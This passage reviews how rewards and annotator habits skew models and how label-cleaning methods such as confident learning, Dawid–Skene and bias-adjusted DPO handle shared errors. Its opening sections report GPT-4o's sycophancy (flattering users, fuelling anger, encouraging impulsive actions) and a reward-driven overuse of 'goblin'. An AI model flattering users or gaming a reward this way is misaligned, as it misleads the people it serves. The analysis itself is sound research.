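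ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. On average, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. OpenAI had designed a reward to encourage this playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward tended to score outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than outputs for the same task without either word.

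The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI also found many examples containing the words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, along with similar overuse of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI describes a loop in which a reward makes a word more common, the model's outputs become training data, and the next round of training reinforces the word.

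OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy option. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress these mentions in Codex, its coding tool.

This habit came from a designed reward, and OpenAI does not attribute it to human raters. A goblin metaphor seldom makes an answer wrong, so the case resembles the "Certainly" trigger more than "python". The evidence that the habit spread from the Nerdy training is strong but indirect, because OpenAI did not report training a comparable model without the reward.

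### The GPT-4o rollback

Human ratings did play a part in an earlier case. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28.

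The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and newer data. Each of these changes had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that they may have caused the problem in combination. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI says that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

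The case fits the theory that optimisation amplifies raters' preference for agreement, and these users were rating answers to their own prompts. But OpenAI has not published a comparison that isolates the effect of the ratings, so their contribution is unknown.

According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news summary of the episode, some testers felt that the model was slightly "off" before its release, but OpenAI went ahead because users responded well in trials. Those trials measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward used, so they were unlikely to reveal a problem with the ratings.

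## Cleaning methods that flag labels a model disputes

Most automatic label cleaning trains a model on a dataset's labels, then uses that model to look for mistakes in the same labels. This can work well when the mistakes are scattered. When they follow a habit the annotators share, the model may learn the habit and flag correct labels as mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-4o trials had a similar weakness.

### Regular patterns before exceptions

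These methods build on two findings from 2017. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that deep networks can memorise wrong labels in their training data and then do poorly on new data. Devansh Arpit and colleagues found that networks first learn patterns that hold for many examples and only later memorise individual exceptions.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 photographs of dogs, and one of them has the label "cat". Early in training, the network will predict "dog" for that photograph too, because the other 999 have taught it what dogs look like. The wrong label then has a high loss, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce:

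loss = −log(probability that the model gives to the recorded label)

A label has a loss of 0.11 if the model gives it a probability of 0.9, and a loss of 3.0 if the model gives it a probability of 0.05. A developer who ranks the labels from highest loss to lowest at this stage should find many of the mistakes near the top.

Both 2017 studies used artificial, random errors. The argument also assumes that wrong labels are exceptions. If annotators had labelled most photographs of dogs in snow as wolves, "wolf" would be part of the pattern the network learns first.

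### Loss, training history and margins

Small-loss selection applies this idea during training. At each step, the network learns only from the examples whose labels have the lowest loss. A network that selects its own examples can reinforce its own mistakes. A popular version called co-teaching therefore trains two networks at once, and each selects examples for the other. The developer has to estimate the error rate in advance to decide how many examples to leave out.

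Other methods use the whole course of training. Data maps, which Swayamdipta and colleagues introduced in 2020, record the probability that the network gives to each label after every pass through the data. A label with a low average probability is suspect. The area under the margin, proposed by Pleiss and colleagues in the same year, compares the recorded label with its strongest rival:

area under the margin = average over training of (score of the recorded label − highest score of any other label)

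The scores are the network's outputs before it converts them to probabilities. A correct label usually has a positive margin from early in training. A wrong label often starts with a negative margin, because the network learns the correct class from similar examples, and the margin becomes positive only if the network memorises the wrong label.

Another precaution is cross-validation. The developer splits the data into parts and checks each part with a model trained on the others, so the model cannot have memorised the labels it is checking. Klie, Webber and Gurevych (2022), in *Annotation Error Detection*, found that detectors missed many more errors without this step. But cross-validation offers little protection against a habit that annotators share, because the other parts of the data contain it too.

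### Confident learning

A fixed cut-off on a model's probabilities causes trouble when the model is more confident about some classes than others. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, gave each class its own threshold. Their method has three steps:

1. Use cross-validation to get the model's probability of every class for every example.
2. For each class j, average the probability of j over all the examples labelled j. This average is the threshold t(j).
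3. Flag an example if the probability of some class other than its label reaches that class's threshold. If several classes reach their thresholds, the most probable one counts as the likely true class.

The flagged examples also give an estimate of how often annotators confuse each pair of classes. Four variants of the method use the flags or this estimate to decide which examples to remove. Northcutt and colleagues compared these variants with a simpler rule that has no thresholds and flags every label that differs from the model's most probable class.

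"Confident Learning: Estimating Uncertainty in Dataset Labels" proves that, under certain conditions, confident learning finds all the wrong labels and no others, even if the model's probabilities are somewhat inaccurate. One condition is that the chance of a given wrong label depends only on the true class. The paper describes this as reasonable for many datasets, since annotators are more likely to mistake a leopard for a jaguar than for a bathtub. But this condition excludes errors that depend on the particular input, and therefore excludes most habits that annotators share.

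### The 10,000 comments again

That condition fails in the hypothetical toxicity dataset, where annotators mark 600 of 1,000 harmless dialect comments toxic. A model that has learned the labels well gives every dialect comment a 0.6 chance of being toxic, since nothing distinguishes the 600 from the other 400, and is certain about every comment not in dialect.

| Comments | Label | Number | Label correct? | Model's probability of "toxic" | Loss of the label |
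|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Toxic | 2,000 | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Harmless, in the dialect | Toxic | 600 | No | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| Harmless, in the dialect | Harmless | 400 | Yes | 0.6 | 0.92 |
| Harmless, other | Harmless | 7,000 | Yes | 0 | 0 |

The two thresholds are

t(toxic) = (2,000 × 1 + 600 × 0.6) / 2,600 ≈ 0.91

t(harmless) = (7,000 × 1 + 400 × 0.4) / 7,400 ≈ 0.97

Confident learning would flag one of the 600 wrong labels only if the model gave "harmless" a probability of at least 0.97. The model gives it 0.4, so the method flags none of them. It doesn't flag the 400 correct dialect labels either, because the model gives the other label a probability of 0.6, which is below that label's threshold of 0.91. The method estimates that the dataset contains no errors.

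The simpler rule does worse because the model's most probable class for every dialect comment is "toxic", so the rule flags the 400 correct labels and none of the wrong ones. If the developer deletes the flagged comments, the share of dialect comments mislabelled "toxic" rises from 60% to 100%.

Ranking by loss puts the same 400 correct labels at the top. Even a developer who knew that 6% of the labels were wrong, and removed the 600 with the highest loss, would delete all 400 correct dialect labels and only 200 of the wrong ones. The area under the margin would also be higher for the wrong labels than for the correct ones once the model had learned the pattern, since the model gives "toxic" the higher score for these comments.

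Random errors give the opposite result. If annotators had flipped 20% of all labels at random, the model would learn to give every comment's correct label a probability of 0.8. The thresholds would be 0.5 for toxic and about 0.76 for harmless, and confident learning would flag all 2,000 wrong labels and no correct ones.

Confident learning can miss a habit even if it affects only a minority of the dialect comments. If annotators wrongly marked only 300 of the 1,000 comments as toxic, the model would give "harmless" a probability of 0.7, still well below a threshold of about 0.97. The simpler rule would flag exactly the 300 wrong labels, because the model's most probable class would be correct.

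A cruder model can also detect wrong labels better, but only because it fails to learn the annotators' habit. A model that couldn't recognise the dialect would give every harmless comment the same 7.5% chance of a toxic label (600 out of 8,000). The threshold for "harmless" would then be 0.925, which all 600 wrongly labelled comments would just reach.

### Injected flips and human mistakes

Most early tests of these methods used errors researchers had added to clean data. Northcutt and colleagues flipped 20% or 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10, making some confusions between classes more likely than others. Confident learning caught 84–91% of the wrong labels, and 67–78% of the labels it flagged were wrong. With 40% of labels flipped, removing the flagged examples raised the final classifier's accuracy from about 60% to 87%. The probability of each flip depended only on the true class, as the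 method assumes.

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, collected human labelling mistakes on the same pictures. Three crowd workers labelled each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and one worker labelled each image in CIFAR-100. For comparison, they made synthetic labels that matched the human rate of confusion between every pair of classes. They then trained a network on each set of labels, with and without co-teaching. The table shows accuracy on correctly labelled test images.

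| Training labels | Wrong labels | Ordinary training: synthetic / human | Co-teaching: synthetic / human |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, majority of three workers | 9% | 92.1% / 87.8% | 91.6% / 91.2% |
| CIFAR-10, first worker | 17% | 91.0% / 85.0% | 91.0% / 90.3% |
| CIFAR-10, a wrong label wherever any worker gave one | 40% | 86.7% / 77.7% | 85.7% / 83.8% |
| CIFAR-100, one worker | 40% | 56.7% / 55.5% | 59.6% / 60.4% |

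On CIFAR-10, human labelling mistakes reduced accuracy more than synthetic ones at the same rate, but co-teaching recovered much of the loss. DivideMix, a more elaborate method that also starts by separating likely correct labels from the rest, reached 92.6% accuracy on the worst set of CIFAR-10 labels, close to the 92.9% from ordinary training on clean labels.

So small-loss selection can work on human errors. One likely reason is that the workers did not share many of these errors. All three gave the same label to 60% of the images, and taking the majority label roughly halved the error rate. The method depends on the correct class being the most common label for similar pictures, which was probably still true in most cases.

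The human errors depended on the image. Wei and colleagues grouped similar pictures within each CIFAR-10 class and found that, in nine of the ten classes, the pattern of mistakes differed between groups by more than chance would explain. Networks also memorised human errors differently from synthetic ones. When the wrong labels were synthetic, a network became confident of the right class for some images and the wrong class for others, whereas with wrong human labels it became confident only of wrong classes.

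In a few CIFAR-100 classes, including "streetcar", "shrew" and "pine tree", workers chose one particular wrong label more often than the correct one. By the majority rule, cleaning should fail on these classes, but an average over 100 classes would hardly show the failure. Some of the other supposed mistakes are debatable. For example, workers tended to label pictures of a man holding a flatfish "man", while the official label was "flatfish".

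The labels that confident learning flags may also differ from the errors that people notice. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found such a mismatch in experiments on CIFAR-10.

### Wrong pictures from web searches

Search engines produce another kind of error. For *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019) searched the web for pictures of the classes in two image datasets, Mini-ImageNet and Stanford Cars. They had three to five people check each of about 213,000 results against its class, which identified some 67,000 wrongly labelled pictures. These replaced between 5% and 80% of the original training images.

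The wrong pictures resembled the correct ones more than randomly mislabelled pictures do, and many showed something outside all the dataset's classes. Confident learning can miss pictures that belong to no class, because the model may spread its probability over so many classes that none reaches its threshold. A loss-based method can still flag them, because the recorded label has a low probability.

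Jiang and colleagues developed a training method that combines loss-based selection with blending pairs of training images. On WebVision, a collection of 2.2 million web images with naturally occurring label errors, the method improved on the best published accuracy by 3%. This is further evidence that loss can help identify real errors, although the gain came from using both techniques together, and search engines' mistakes differ from those of human annotators.

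### Labels from rules, crowds and language models

Text datasets gave less encouraging results. In *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) trained BERT to classify news by topic. When they randomly replaced 70% of the labels in an English dataset with wrong ones, accuracy fell by only about 10%. They also used Hausa and Yorùbá news labelled by hand-written rules, such as matching a list of African countries and capitals for the topic "Africa". About half of the Hausa labels were wrong, and accuracy was up to 35% lower than with correct labels.

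The losses help explain the difference. With random errors, ranking labels by loss separated wrong from correct ones with an AUC above 0.9. The AUC was much lower with errors from the rules, and BERT learned correct and wrong labels at similar rates. Zhu and colleagues suggest that BERT fits errors more easily when they depend on features of the text.

They also tried four methods for handling label errors, including co-teaching, and gave some of them the true error rates. The best method improved accuracy by less than 1.5% on labels produced by rules and less than 4% on labels with random errors. BERT already came close to its best result if training stopped early, at the point where accuracy peaked on a validation set with the same kind of errors.

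*NoiseBench* (Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024) compared real label errors from several sources on the same 5,885 sentences from news articles. Experts, crowd workers, a database lookup, a set of rules and GPT-3.5 had each labelled the names of people, places and organisations. The researchers trained a language model on each set of labels, with and without confident learning. They also trained it on only the sentences whose labels were entirely correct, to measure how much a perfect filter would help. The table gives F1 scores on clean test data.

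| Source of labels | Error rate | No cleaning | Confident learning | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5.5% | 89.8 | 90.0 | 90.3 |
| Crowd workers, majority vote | 36.6% | 70.5 | 70.0 | 86.0 |
| Database lookup | 31.3% | 70.8 | 71.4 | 83.1 |
| Rules | 40.4% | 65.9 | 65.8 | 81.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.6% | 62.6 | 61.8 | 75.7 |

Confident learning made almost no difference, although a perfect filter would have raised four of the five scores by more than 12 points. Averaged over all versions of the data, including a clean one, the model scored 77.2 without cleaning and 77.0 with confident learning. The best of the six methods compared averaged 78.4.

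The researchers also made artificial errors with the same rates of confusion between classes as each real set. On average, models scored 2.5 points higher with these than with the real errors, though the labels produced by rules were an exception. With artificial errors, the model's predictions at first matched the correct labels more often than the wrong ones it was training on, as the 2017 findings predict, but with real errors it fitted the noisy labels from the start. Stopping training at the best possible moment therefore raised the average score by only 0.6 points.

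Merdjanovska and colleagues conclude that real errors contain patterns a model can learn. The real errors in their examples are plausible, such as labelling "Swiss" as a location, whereas the artificial errors fall on arbitrary words.

### Comparing error detectors

Accuracy after cleaning is an indirect test of whether a method finds wrong labels. Klie and colleagues tested detection directly by running 18 methods on nine English datasets whose wrong labels were known. The table shows six of the datasets and four of the methods. Two of these methods rank labels from most to least suspect and are scored by average precision, which is higher when wrong labels come near the top. The other two mark each label as wrong or not and are scored by F1. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

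| Dataset | Source of errors | Loss | Data maps | Confident learning | Label differs from prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATIS (travel requests) | Injected | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| GUM (parts of speech) | Injected | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| SST (film reviews) | Injected | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | Original labels | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| CoNLL-2003 (names in news) | Expert annotators | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
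| Companies (details in requests) | Crowd workers | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

Injected errors were generally easier to find, but this also depended on the task. The methods did poorly on injected errors in SST but fairly well on the crowd workers' errors in the company dataset. Across all nine datasets, simply flagging every label that differs from the model's prediction worked better overall than confident learning.

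Klie and colleagues then looked at which of the 293 errors in CoNLL-2003 the methods had found. Some were plain mistakes, such as labelling the Iberian peninsula an organisation. Others were inconsistencies, where similar cases had different labels, such as the name of a country's sports team being labelled sometimes as a location and sometimes as an organisation. Inconsistencies made up about three quarters of the errors that fewer than a quarter of the methods detected, but no more than half of the errors that were easiest to detect. The researchers attribute this to the inconsistencies being common, which made a model trained on the labels unlikely to flag them.

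Two methods that train no model found 63% of the inconsistencies of medium difficulty, compared with 36% for loss and 13% for confident learning. They count how often the same word has different labels, and they work best when the correct label is still the more common one. They missed most of the other errors.

Even these results probably overstate how well the detectors work. Earlier researchers corrected CoNLL-2003 by checking only the labels that a group of models disputed. The known errors in IMDb are likewise labels that confident learning flagged and crowd workers then rejected. An error that no model disputed would count as a correct label in both datasets, so the benchmark can't measure how many of those errors the methods miss.

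### Errors in well-known test sets

Despite these limits, model-based flags have uncovered many real mistakes. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller applied confident learning in 2021 to ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. Five crowd workers checked each flagged example, except in the two largest datasets, where they checked a sample. On average, they confirmed 51% of the flags as errors. The proportion varied from 15 of 100 in MNIST to 275 of 307 in AudioSet, a collection of sound clips. The researchers estimate that an average of at least 3.3% of labels across the ten test sets are wrong.

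The method is particularly useful for finding badly defined classes. In ImageNet's training data, *Confident Learning* found the most confusion between "projectile" and "missile", with 645 suspected errors, followed by "tub" and "bathtub". It also found two separate classes called "maillot". Someone checking individual pictures could easily miss such problems because each label looks reasonable by itself.

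To find out what the flags had missed, experts reviewed nearly 2,000 ImageNet test images, about half of them unflagged. They judged 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the unflagged ones to be mislabelled. Flagged images were thus 2.6 times as likely to be mislabelled, which makes flags useful to a developer who can check only part of a dataset. But 89% of all the test images had no flag, so these figures suggest that only about a quarter of the mislabelled images were flagged. Many of those the flags missed also showed an object from another class. Plain mistakes, where one other label was clearly right, made up 18% of flagged images and 3% of unflagged ones.

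Northcutt and colleagues also tested 34 image classifiers on the flagged pictures for which people had agreed on a new label. NASNet, a large network, ranked first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, went from last to first. The larger networks had evidently learned more of the regularities in ImageNet's wrong labels. Part of the reversal may be due to the researchers' use of a ResNet-50 model to flag the pictures, since similar networks would tend to dispute the same labels. Still, a more capable model may be worse at detecting errors that follow a pattern, as in the dialect example.

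### Cleaning preference data

For preference data, the equivalent of a high loss is a small or negative reward gap:

reward gap = score of the response that the rater chose − score of the response that the rater rejected

A developer can train a reward model on the dataset, then remove or reverse the choices with the smallest reward gaps. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the loss of a recorded choice is −log σ(reward gap), so these are also the choices with the highest loss.

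If raters choose agreement over correction in 62% of mixed pairs, and nothing else affects the scores, an accurate reward model gives every agreeing response the higher score. The gap is then negative only in the 38% of pairs where the rater chose the correction. Removing or reversing all of those choices would raise the preference for agreement from 62% to 100%.

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four datasets, some labelled by people and some by language models. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each cleaned dataset using DPO, then scored its responses with a separate reward model. The table shows average scores for some of the methods.

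| Method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove choices with the smallest reward gaps | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Reverse those choices | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Remove choices that most of six outside reward models dispute | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Reverse those choices | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
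| Keep only complex prompts, ignoring the choices | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Removing disputed choices usually worked better than reversing them. The best method took a majority vote of six public reward models instead of training new ones on the dataset. Across eight training algorithms and the four datasets, it raised the score in 30 of 32 cases. In one of the other two, the score fell from 6.92 to 4.31.

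Checking labels with a model trained on them is circular, and outside reward models avoid this problem only if their own training data did not include those labels. The higher scores also don't show that these models found raters' mistakes. Yeh and Li examined 50 of the disputed choices in HelpSteer2 and found that many had poor prompts, such as a simple greeting or a request to describe products without any information about them. Raters had chosen correctly in some of the 50 cases, which helps explain why reversing disputed choices did harm. The method that kept complex prompts did not use the raters' choices, yet it improved the score on three of the four datasets. Much of the benefit of cleaning may therefore come from better prompts.

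The evaluation could also miss a habit that its judges share with the six voting models. A reward model scored the responses, and in a second test GPT-4o compared them. If these judges and the voting models all favour long answers, removing the cases where a rater preferred a short one would make the results look better. Yeh and Li compared GPT-4o's judgements with human ones on 50 examples and found high agreement, but people may favour long answers too. They acknowledge that without a set of verified choices, they couldn't measure how many wrong labels each method found or how many correct ones it removed.

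## Comparing annotators with one another

When several annotators label the same items, a developer can look for errors by comparing their labels, without relying on a model's predictions. This works well for finding one person whose labels differ from everyone else's. It can't reveal a habit that all the annotators share, and when most of them share a habit, the few who don't can look unreliable.

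### The Dawid–Skene method

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed the standard method for medical records, where answers about the same patient can conflict and nobody knows the true one. The method describes each annotator with a confusion matrix, a table of how likely the annotator is to record each label for each true class. A developer who knew the true labels could fill in these tables by counting, and one who knew the tables could work out the most probable labels. With neither, the method alternates between the two:

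1. Guess the true label of every item, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct. Calculate how common each class is and how often each annotator gives each label to items of that class.
3. Use these figures to recalculate the probability of every possible true label for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing, counting each item in proportion to its probabilities.

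The calculation in step 3 is

P(true class is k) ∝ (frequency of class k) × P(annotator 1's label | k) × P(annotator 2's label | k) × …

Suppose half of all comments are toxic. Annotators A and B each mark 90% of toxic comments toxic, but also 60% of harmless ones. Annotator C marks 90% of toxic comments toxic and only 5% of harmless ones. If A and B call a comment toxic and C calls it harmless, the two products are

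toxic: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.041

harmless: 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.171

The comment therefore has only a 19% chance of being toxic, and the method overrules the majority. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) points out that majority voting implicitly assumes that annotators are equally reliable and err independently. Dawid–Skene drops the assumption of equal reliability but still assumes independent errors, as do the simplest label models for rules.

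The Dawid–Skene method also assumes that an annotator's error rates are the same for every item in a class. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) describes a case where this assumption fails, with two types of item and two groups of workers, each group expert on one type and ignorant of the other. Majority voting's error rate falls exponentially fast in this case, but Dawid–Skene's can't fall that fast.

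Researchers now use the method on language models too. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends it when several models label the same items and may each have their own biases. It also describes GLAD, an extension that takes the difficulty of each item into account:

P(label is correct) = σ(annotator's ability × item's easiness)

If both numbers are positive, this probability is always above one half. GLAD therefore cannot easily represent an item that most capable annotators get wrong, as happens when they share a habit.

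### When the dissenter is right

Suppose five annotators label 100 comments, of which 40 are toxic, 40 are harmless and in standard English, and 20 are harmless and in a dialect. An annotator with the habit marks all 20 dialect comments toxic. Nobody makes any other errors. The table shows the output of Dawid–Skene when one annotator has the habit and when four do.

| | Only annotator 5 has the habit | Annotators 1–4 have the habit |
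|---|---|---|
| Votes on each dialect comment | 4 harmless, 1 toxic | 4 toxic, 1 harmless |
| Estimated true label | Harmless | Toxic |
| Estimated errors of annotators 1–4 | None | None |
| Estimated errors of annotator 5 | Marks 33% of harmless comments toxic | Marks 33% of toxic comments harmless |
| Actual errors | Annotator 5 marks 33% of harmless comments toxic | Annotators 1–4 mark 33% of harmless comments toxic |

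In the first case, the method identifies the deviant annotator and the exact mistake, but in the second it wrongly estimates that the only accurate annotator misses a third of toxic comments. *Deep Learning from Crowds* (Rodrigues and Pereira, 2018) mentions a method that turns Dawid–Skene's estimates into a quality score for each worker, so that developers can remove those with the lowest scores. In the second case, they would remove the only annotator without the habit.

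Annotators 1–4 never disagree, so the method treats them as always right, just as a label model does with two spam rules that share a keyword.

### Neural networks that model annotators

Dawid–Skene uses only the labels. Neural versions also use the items, so they can learn even when most items have just one or two labels. Rodrigues and Pereira's network first predicts the true class, and then a separate layer for each annotator converts this into a prediction of the label that annotator would give. Training compares the second prediction with the recorded label. If one annotator often labels dogs as cats, that annotator's layer can learn the habit, so the shared part of the network can still learn what dogs look like. The developer removes the annotator layers after training.

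Rodrigues and Pereira tested this on LabelMe, a set of photographs of eight kinds of scene, labelled by crowd workers. Accuracy was 76.7% for a network trained on majority votes, 80.8% for one trained on Dawid–Skene's labels, and 83.2% for one with annotator layers, compared with 90.0% for training on the true labels. Their method assumes that random or adversarial annotators are not the vast majority.

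Adding these layers creates a new problem, because the network can explain the same labels in different ways. It might learn the true classes and attribute the errors to the annotators, or learn the errors itself and treat the annotators as perfect. Tanno, Saeedi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion*, added a penalty that pushes the network towards the first explanation. It lowers the estimated accuracy of the annotators as far as the labels allow:

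loss = mismatch with the recorded labels + λ × (sum of the annotators' estimated probabilities of labelling each class correctly)

They proved that this recovers the true confusion matrices if the network fits the labels perfectly and, averaged over annotators, each class's correct label is more likely than any confusion with another class. The proof assumes that errors depend only on the true class, not on the particular picture. The hypothetical dataset in which annotators mark 60% of harmless dialect comments toxic, and make no other errors, shows why this matters. For each comment x, the model has to satisfy

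share of "toxic" labels = s × p(x) + a × (1 − p(x))

where p(x) is the probability that the comment is toxic, s is the chance that an annotator marks a toxic comment toxic, and a is the chance for a harmless one. Toxic comments always get the right label, so s must be 1. Harmless comments outside the dialect never get a "toxic" label, so a must be 0. The only remaining way to explain the dialect comments is that each has a 60% chance of being toxic, and the penalty can't change that. (Swapping the two classes throughout would also fit, but Tanno and colleagues' condition rules it out.)

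### Separating common from individual confusion

Chu, Ma and Wang (2021), in *Learning from Crowds by Modeling Common Confusions*, set out to model shared errors directly. In LabelMe, 61.0% of annotators had labelled a street as "inside city", and in a set of music clips, 63.6% had labelled metal as rock. Their model has one confusion matrix for all annotators as well as one for each individual:

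P(label) = ω × P(label | common matrix) + (1 − ω) × P(label | individual matrix)

The weight ω depends on both the annotator and the item. Chu and colleagues assume that people use their own expertise on items they are confident about and common sense on the rest. For example, nearly anyone might mistake a tiny bird against the sky for an aeroplane.

The model can detect a shared error because it assumes that annotators confuse the same classes on difficult items, and that the network can tell the true class from the item's features. A street picture that is hard to label may still look like the streets that annotators labelled correctly. If every annotator always labelled streets as "inside city", the model would have no correctly labelled streets to learn from, and the labels would be the same as if those pictures really belonged to that class.

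This model can represent the dialect habit, since ω can be high for dialect comments and low for others. But it could fit the labels equally well by treating 60% of those comments as toxic. Chu and colleagues also penalised similarity between the common and individual matrices, which raised accuracy on LabelMe from 85.7% to 87.1%, compared with 85.3% for the best competing method. On open country images, which 44.1% of annotators had confused with forest, their model was 67.2% accurate and the best competitor was 54.2% accurate. These gains show that a model can correct some shared confusions when the labels also contain enough correct examples.

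The explanation the network learns can also depend on its starting point. In *Annot-Mix*, Herde, Lührs and colleagues (2024) compared their own newer model with these three and five others on eleven datasets, and reported that theirs performed best. Their model allows an annotator's confusion matrix to vary with the item, but they point out that the data alone do not determine such a model. As is common, they start by assuming that annotators are mostly right, and they set the initial chance of a correct label at 90%.

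### What preference votes leave undecided

For preference data, *BA-DPO* states exactly what a comparison of annotators can and can't reveal. Its method, bias-adjusted DPO, adds a number θₖ to the Bradley–Terry model for how much annotator k favours a chosen attribute, such as a bulleted list:

P(annotator k prefers y to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′) + θₖ × (g(y) − g(y′)))

Here g is 1 for a response with the attribute and 0 for one without. Now add any constant c to the score of every response with the attribute, and subtract c from every annotator's bias. For a pair in which only y has the attribute, the predicted vote depends on

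(r(x, y) + c) − r(x, y′) + (θₖ − c) = r(x, y) − r(x, y′) + θₖ

The constant cancels, so every predicted vote stays the same. The paper proves that the votes determine the differences between annotators' biases but not their average. This result requires that shared comparisons link all the annotators, directly or through others, and that exactly one response in each of those comparisons has the attribute. Apart from changes to the scores that ordinary DPO can't detect either, these shifts are the only changes that leave the predicted votes the same.

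For example, suppose three annotators each compare many answers with otherwise identical versions that use a bulleted list.

| | Chooses the list | Bias if a list adds no quality | Bias if a list is worth 1 point | Bias if a list costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 62% | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Annotator 2 | 73% | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Annotator 3 | 82% | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Annotator 3's bias is one point higher than annotator 1's in every column. More votes would make the percentages more precise, but wouldn't show which column is right.

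The choice of column affects the trained policy. Here β again stands for optimisation strength (*BA-DPO* uses the symbol for its inverse). Moving an amount c from the annotators' shared bias into the reward multiplies the odds of a response with the attribute, relative to its counterpart without it, by e^(βc). The experiments set the penalty for drifting from the starting model to 0.1, so β is 10. At that strength, a shift of 0.34 points raises the chance of the attribute from 50% to about 97%.

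A developer therefore has to choose the level. By default, bias-adjusted DPO keeps the policy's rate of using the attribute near that of the starting model, which preserves any bias that model already had. The developer can instead set a target, such as using men's and women's names equally often. The paper calls this choice normative and says the labels don't determine it. A small set of votes from unbiased annotators could also set the level, but the researchers did not test this, and someone would have to establish that the annotators were unbiased.

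### Signatures with planted biases

To test the method, the researchers added a signature to most of the responses in about 7,200 pairs and simulated 60 annotators who favoured certain names. The names were typical of women or men and of Black or white Americans. Some pairs contained the same response signed with two different names, so only the name could affect the vote. The starting models used each kind of name about equally often. The table shows how often the policies chose each kind after training.

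| Training | Women's names: Qwen 0.5B | Women's names: Llama 8B | Black-coded names: Qwen 0.5B | Black-coded names: Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 49.8% | 46.5% | 51.7% | 52.1% |
| Ordinary DPO | 96.4% | 96.7% | 99.1% | 98.6% |
| DPO that gives more weight to poorly fitted groups | 92.7% | 94.5% | 94.1% | 90.4% |
| Bias-adjusted DPO | 54.9% | 49.2% | 60.8% | 55.5% |

Bias-adjusted DPO with a single bias for all annotators removed 81–95% of the shift without lowering quality scores from a separate reward model. When a bias was estimated for each annotator instead, the estimates had correlations of 0.95 and 0.98 with the planted values, but the policy hardly changed. The policy's input doesn't identify who will judge the response, so the policy can learn only what the annotators have in common.

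The votes alone could not show that the shared preference was a bias. The researchers supplied that information by declaring names to be the attribute. Training then attributed most of the preference to the annotators because the bias parameter was learned faster than the policy. When the researchers randomly reassigned votes among 60 separate bias parameters, these were learned more slowly, and the method removed only 25% of the shift for women's names and 14% for Black-coded names.

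The developer also has to know which attribute to declare. In a single run with the small Qwen model, the researchers declared only the gender of the names. The policy still chose Black-coded names 98.6% of the time, and the method removed just 28% of the shift towards women's names.

Another experiment showed that a developer can choose the level. The researchers took the small policy that ordinary DPO had biased and trained it on its own responses, with a fixed adjustment and no new votes. They brought both rates close to 50%, and in other runs close to 30% or 70%. But the simulated annotators followed the same formula as the method, so these results don't show how well it works when real preferences are more complicated.

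### Length in MultiPref

MultiPref provides a more realistic test. It contains 30,847 usable judgements by 227 crowd workers and experts, and records who made each one. When one response had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, the longer one won 73% of the votes.

Ordinary DPO lengthened the small Qwen model's answers from an average of 289 tokens to 385. Bias-adjusted DPO lengthened them to 335–341, depending on whether it estimated separate biases for individual annotators. The 8B Llama model's answers went from 310 tokens to 378 with ordinary DPO and to 344–347 with the adjustment. The adjustment therefore removed about half of the increase in both models.

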